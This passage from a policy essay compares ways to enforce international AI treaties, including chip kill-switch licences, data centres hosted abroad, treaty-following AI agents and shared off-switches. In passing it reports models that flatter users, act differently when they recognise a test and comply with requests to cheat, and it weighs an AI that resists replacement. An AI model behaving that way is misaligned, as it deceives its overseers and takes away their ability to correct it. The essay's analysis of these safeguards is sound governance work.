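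The drafters also cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran. Both are evidence that states take such action, but do not establish that it is lawful. Many international lawyers rejected the claim that the 2025 strikes were self-defence.

For parties to the treaty, consent may be a better legal basis. A state can allow foreign forces to act on its territory, and A would arguably do so by ratifying Article XII. Turkey relied on a similar argument when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Cyprus had accepted a treaty in 1960 that gave Turkey, Greece and Britain a right to act to restore its constitutional order. Other governments disputed that this right allowed an invasion. A would also claim that giving notice withdrew its consent. A country that never signed has not consented, and the Charter's ban on force prevails over any treaty that contradicts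 it.

B and C could launch a missile strike on A even with a weak legal case, but they could lose support. Countries that might join an embargo could refuse to endorse an attack, and A could present itself as the victim.

### The middle-power agreement

The MIRI draft needs both superpowers from the start. Amadori and colleagues, who warned of the Vassal's Wager, designed an agreement that middle powers could begin without them. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. This threshold is meant to keep early members from provoking a superpower before they have enough weight to pressure it.

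The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, but have only about 9 percent of its people. They would need to be joined by countries with roughly 900 million more. India alone would be enough, as would Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. Many of these countries play little part in making chips and trade heavily with one or both superpowers, so they may see less reason to take the risk.

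Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside a system of inspection, and limit imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also set red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty, rising from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. Members would claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research, on the theory that it is equivalent to an imminent armed attack. This claim is open to the same legal objections as MIRI's, with the added difficulty that a superpower outside the agreement has not consented to any of its terms.

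All members would impose each penalty together, so no government would have to decide alone whether to confront A, and A could not easily single out the first one to act. A could still try to buy off members one at a time. Fixing penalties in advance also leaves less opportunity for delays like those that let Italy finish conquering Ethiopia.

Sanctions research suggests that gradual pressure gives a target time to adapt. The middle-power agreement partly avoids this because its penalties depend on how dangerous the research is, so A would face the heaviest penalty at once if it went straight to the most dangerous kind. But if A crossed one threshold a year, adapting to each penalty would prepare it for the next, and it might have replaced most of its former imports by the time it was fully isolated.

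Amadori and colleagues hope that as the coalition grows, staying outside will hurt a superpower more and more. Each superpower could then badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. But they concede that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach and will accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and that more extreme measures might then be necessary. In a discussion of the proposal, they suggested that economic pressure could at least slow a superpower while middle powers improved their military deterrents. So even they accept that force may be needed if the coalition forms late. Forethought instead advises the same countries to help the United States beat China and bargain over the proceeds, which would make a late start more likely.

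### Promises a leader cannot take back

Another approach is to build the safeguard into the AI system or its hardware, so that it still works after B and C have lost their leverage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish *costly signals*, which leave a state worse off if it breaks its promise or reveal its intentions, from *foreclosure guarantees*, which make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible.

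Costly signals have two problems. The first is that the balance of power shifts. A fine that looks huge today may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown enormously, and an aggressive government could behave well for years while it waited for its advantage. The second is that governments change. B and C might trust A's current president completely and still worry about the next one, or about what absolute power would do to this one. A foreclosure guarantee avoids both problems if it really removes the option.

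Patell and Guest think credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that one state will gain overwhelming power, but easier under more realistic uncertainty. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that A would then get it, and a 40 percent chance that A would use it to destroy B's independence. The overall danger is 10 percent. A safeguard that cuts the 40 percent to 20 lowers the overall danger to 5 percent, which may be enough to keep B from starting a preventive war. The safeguard might also need to last only until B catches up. But a safeguard that reassures B may not be strong enough to hold A to a treaty if A does gain a decisive advantage.

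### Chips that stop without permission

Scher and colleagues mention several stronger devices that they left out of their draft. In one, every new AI chip would contain a lock that needs regular approval from several countries. If A broke the treaty, the others would withhold approval and its chips would shut down. In another, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable those centres.

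An expiring licence lets B and C punish A by doing nothing, whereas sanctions and force normally require a dangerous step that they may be too afraid to take. A could still threaten them into renewing the licence, so the rules for renewal are very important.

Suppose five other countries hold the keys. In a normal year, each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing to renew, perhaps because of an unrelated quarrel. After a breach, each has a 20 percent chance of giving in to A and renewing anyway.

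| Approvals needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that A keeps its chips running after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any four | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Any one | Almost zero | 67% |

Requiring four approvals looks like a reasonable compromise, but the figures depend on the countries deciding independently, and A could threaten all five at once. A wrongful shutdown could also be disastrous for a country whose hospitals and power grid depended on AI, so A would probably demand exemptions, which would give it unlocked chips.

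The technology was not ready for this job in late 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that remote verification of chips was at an early stage, and thought that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. They still listed tamper-resistant locks as a technology governments should start developing. There is no public evidence that anyone has since produced a lock that could resist a major state holding the chips. Politics is another obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied having any and argued that kill switches would help hackers.

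Locks would not affect chips made earlier. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has a lock, 70 percent of that power would be locked after one year and 97 percent after three. But the danger depends on the number of unlocked chips rather than their share of the total, as Scher and colleagues argue about unmonitored chips. If A had kept a million old H100s, it could still complete the month-long training run described above.

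The leading state, A, might remove the locks, obtain the keys, or build its own chips without locks. Better AI makes all of these easier. A could also finish training a system that needs much less computing to run than to train, then move it to hardware outside the licensing scheme. The locks are therefore most effective during training, and B and C would have to keep checking that nobody was secretly making chips without them.

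### Data centres on several states' territory

The MIRI commentary also suggests that the parties could put important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology, since companies already run large data centres abroad. The difficulty is mainly persuading A to accept a vulnerable position.

The benefit depends on how much of its computing power A keeps at home. If 60 percent is abroad and the hosts seize it, A loses about nine months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. If 90 percent is abroad, it loses almost two years. If there were also an embargo on new chips, A would have to rely on better algorithms. On the assumptions used earlier for chips, it would then need about 2.6 years to make up a 90 percent loss.

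That would be a serious penalty for a state still building a superintelligence. It would be much weaker once the system exists, because A can copy a trained model far more easily than it can move a data centre. A could keep a copy at home and run it on a smaller scale while it built more capacity. B and C could try to prevent this by allowing the model to run only at the shared sites and guarding it jointly, but a single theft by A's own staff would be enough to defeat this.

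The choice of host countries also creates problems. A small country might be afraid to seize a superpower's property, while a hostile one might seize it without good reason. Spreading the sites over several countries limits what any one host can do to A, but then several hosts must act together to stop A. Few countries would suit both sides, since A would probably insist on neutral hosts, and B and C on hosts brave enough to seize A's property.

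### AI systems that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), suggests building treaty compliance into AI agents, which would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. It gives the example of promises to share the benefits of AI, which could become almost irrevocable if the agents refused to help break them.

Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might violate. It would interpret them, consulting other law or the rulings of an arbitration body if necessary, and then estimate how likely the plan is to breach the treaty. If the risk is above an agreed limit, it would refuse. Even a strict limit could permit many violations. Under a limit of 5 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 borderline decisions a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being a breach, would commit about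 20 breaches a year.

A government that plans to cheat currently needs officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse or tell the press. The MIRI draft relies on this and offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. An ordinary AI agent has no career to lose and no foreign bank account to freeze, and it may obey orders that a person would find shameful. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. As A replaces its staff with AI, it loses many of the people who might have exposed a breach, unless the agents themselves refuse to take part.

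LawAI considers today's agents too brittle and unreliable for the job. AI-written legal arguments entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition earned average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect, but judges found their legal analysis weak. Other researchers found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law and give a plausible answer without using it. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a government's own agent might accept a very strained reading of the treaty because it suits the government. Some models behave well when they recognise that they are being tested and differently at other times.

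Even if an AI agent followed the treaty perfectly, B and C would still have to verify that A used it everywhere, including in secret military departments, and had not retrained it or handed the forbidden work to another model. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing the instructions that guide each system, but acknowledges that checking which instructions are actually in use is a new problem. It is also unclear whether A would be responsible under international law for what its agents did, so LawAI recommends treating their actions as those of the state.

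A leader could remove this safeguard without altering any chips, by switching to a different AI. To prevent that, the treaty would have to control which models A's computers can run, or rely on a superintelligence that resists being replaced. The second solution has the same drawback as Davidson's plan for an AI that refuses to attack American allies, because humans would have to give up the power to correct the AI.

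### Multi-sovereign deterrence

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan addressed mainly to European governments, is meant to prevent any state from becoming a leader. An international organisation would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing in a few remote facilities and develop AI there. All members could use its systems for approved purposes, under quotas that would increasingly reflect population and need. The organisation would monitor everything the AI did in the outside world.

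Members would also have their own ways to stop it. A group of about 30 percent of them could switch off computing facilities, though the plan allows for a higher threshold. In a body of 20, that would be six countries, so A would have to win over or intimidate at least 15 to prevent a shutdown. States with enough military power could bomb the facilities as a last resort, which is one reason for placing them far from cities.

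The proposal has considerable drawbacks. A body that controls most of the world's computing could itself become dangerous, and a minority of members could threaten to switch that computing off to win concessions on other issues. The United States would have to give up its lead. The proposal also faces many of the objections that defeated the Baruch Plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same comparison for international AI monopolies in general, and questions whether limits on superintelligence could be verified and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring.

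Getting there could also be dangerous. European states would warn that they might respond to uncontrolled AI development with market restrictions, then cyberattacks and sabotage, and eventually missile strikes. They would do this in the hope of persuading other governments to cooperate, but the plan leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm. If the United States ignored the warnings, Europe would have to back down or attack a nuclear power that much of it depends on for protection.

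The plan is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in May 1950 and whose institutions began work a little over two years later. The author thinks a leader would need more than three to five years after reaching human-level AI to gain a decisive military advantage, so a similar pace could be fast enough. But the author doubts that France would start applying pressure before AI was doing much of AI research. By then, A might be pulling ahead economically, and it would have little reason to hand over its data centres.

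### Safeguards for a halt and safeguards for sharing power

Suppose A builds a superintelligence under a power-sharing treaty, then refuses to let the joint council direct it. Article XV's rules on dismantling chips cannot help B and C, because the treaty allowed A to build the system. The middle powers' trade penalties would still hurt A if it needed imports, but a superintelligence would help it replace those imports.

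Chip licences and foreign data centres might still work in March. If nearly all of A's computing power is in licence-locked chips or abroad, A cannot run its system on a large scale without permission. Five years later, A may have its own factories and chips. Treaty-following AI could remain a safeguard for longer because it does not depend on A's imports, but only if A cannot retrain or replace the system.

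| Arrangement | Use under a halt treaty | Use against the holder under a power-sharing treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling chips on exit | Creates an early, visible breach | Almost none |
| Trade penalties tied to red lines | Can deter or slow a project | Only while the holder needs imports |
| Chip licences | Can stop training | Until the holder has enough unlocked chips |
| Data centres abroad | Can interrupt training | Until the holder can run a copy at home |
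| Treaty-following AI | Can refuse to help with banned research | Until the holder retrains or replaces it |
| Shared computing and off-switches | Can enforce a pause | As long as no member builds its own supply |

Some of these measures would work better together. A treaty-following AI could run on licensed chips in several countries, with joint guards to keep A from copying it. A would then have to defeat both the locks on the chips and the guards before it could replace the AI. B and C would need to see these measures working before they held back their own programmes, since A would have much less reason to install them afterwards.
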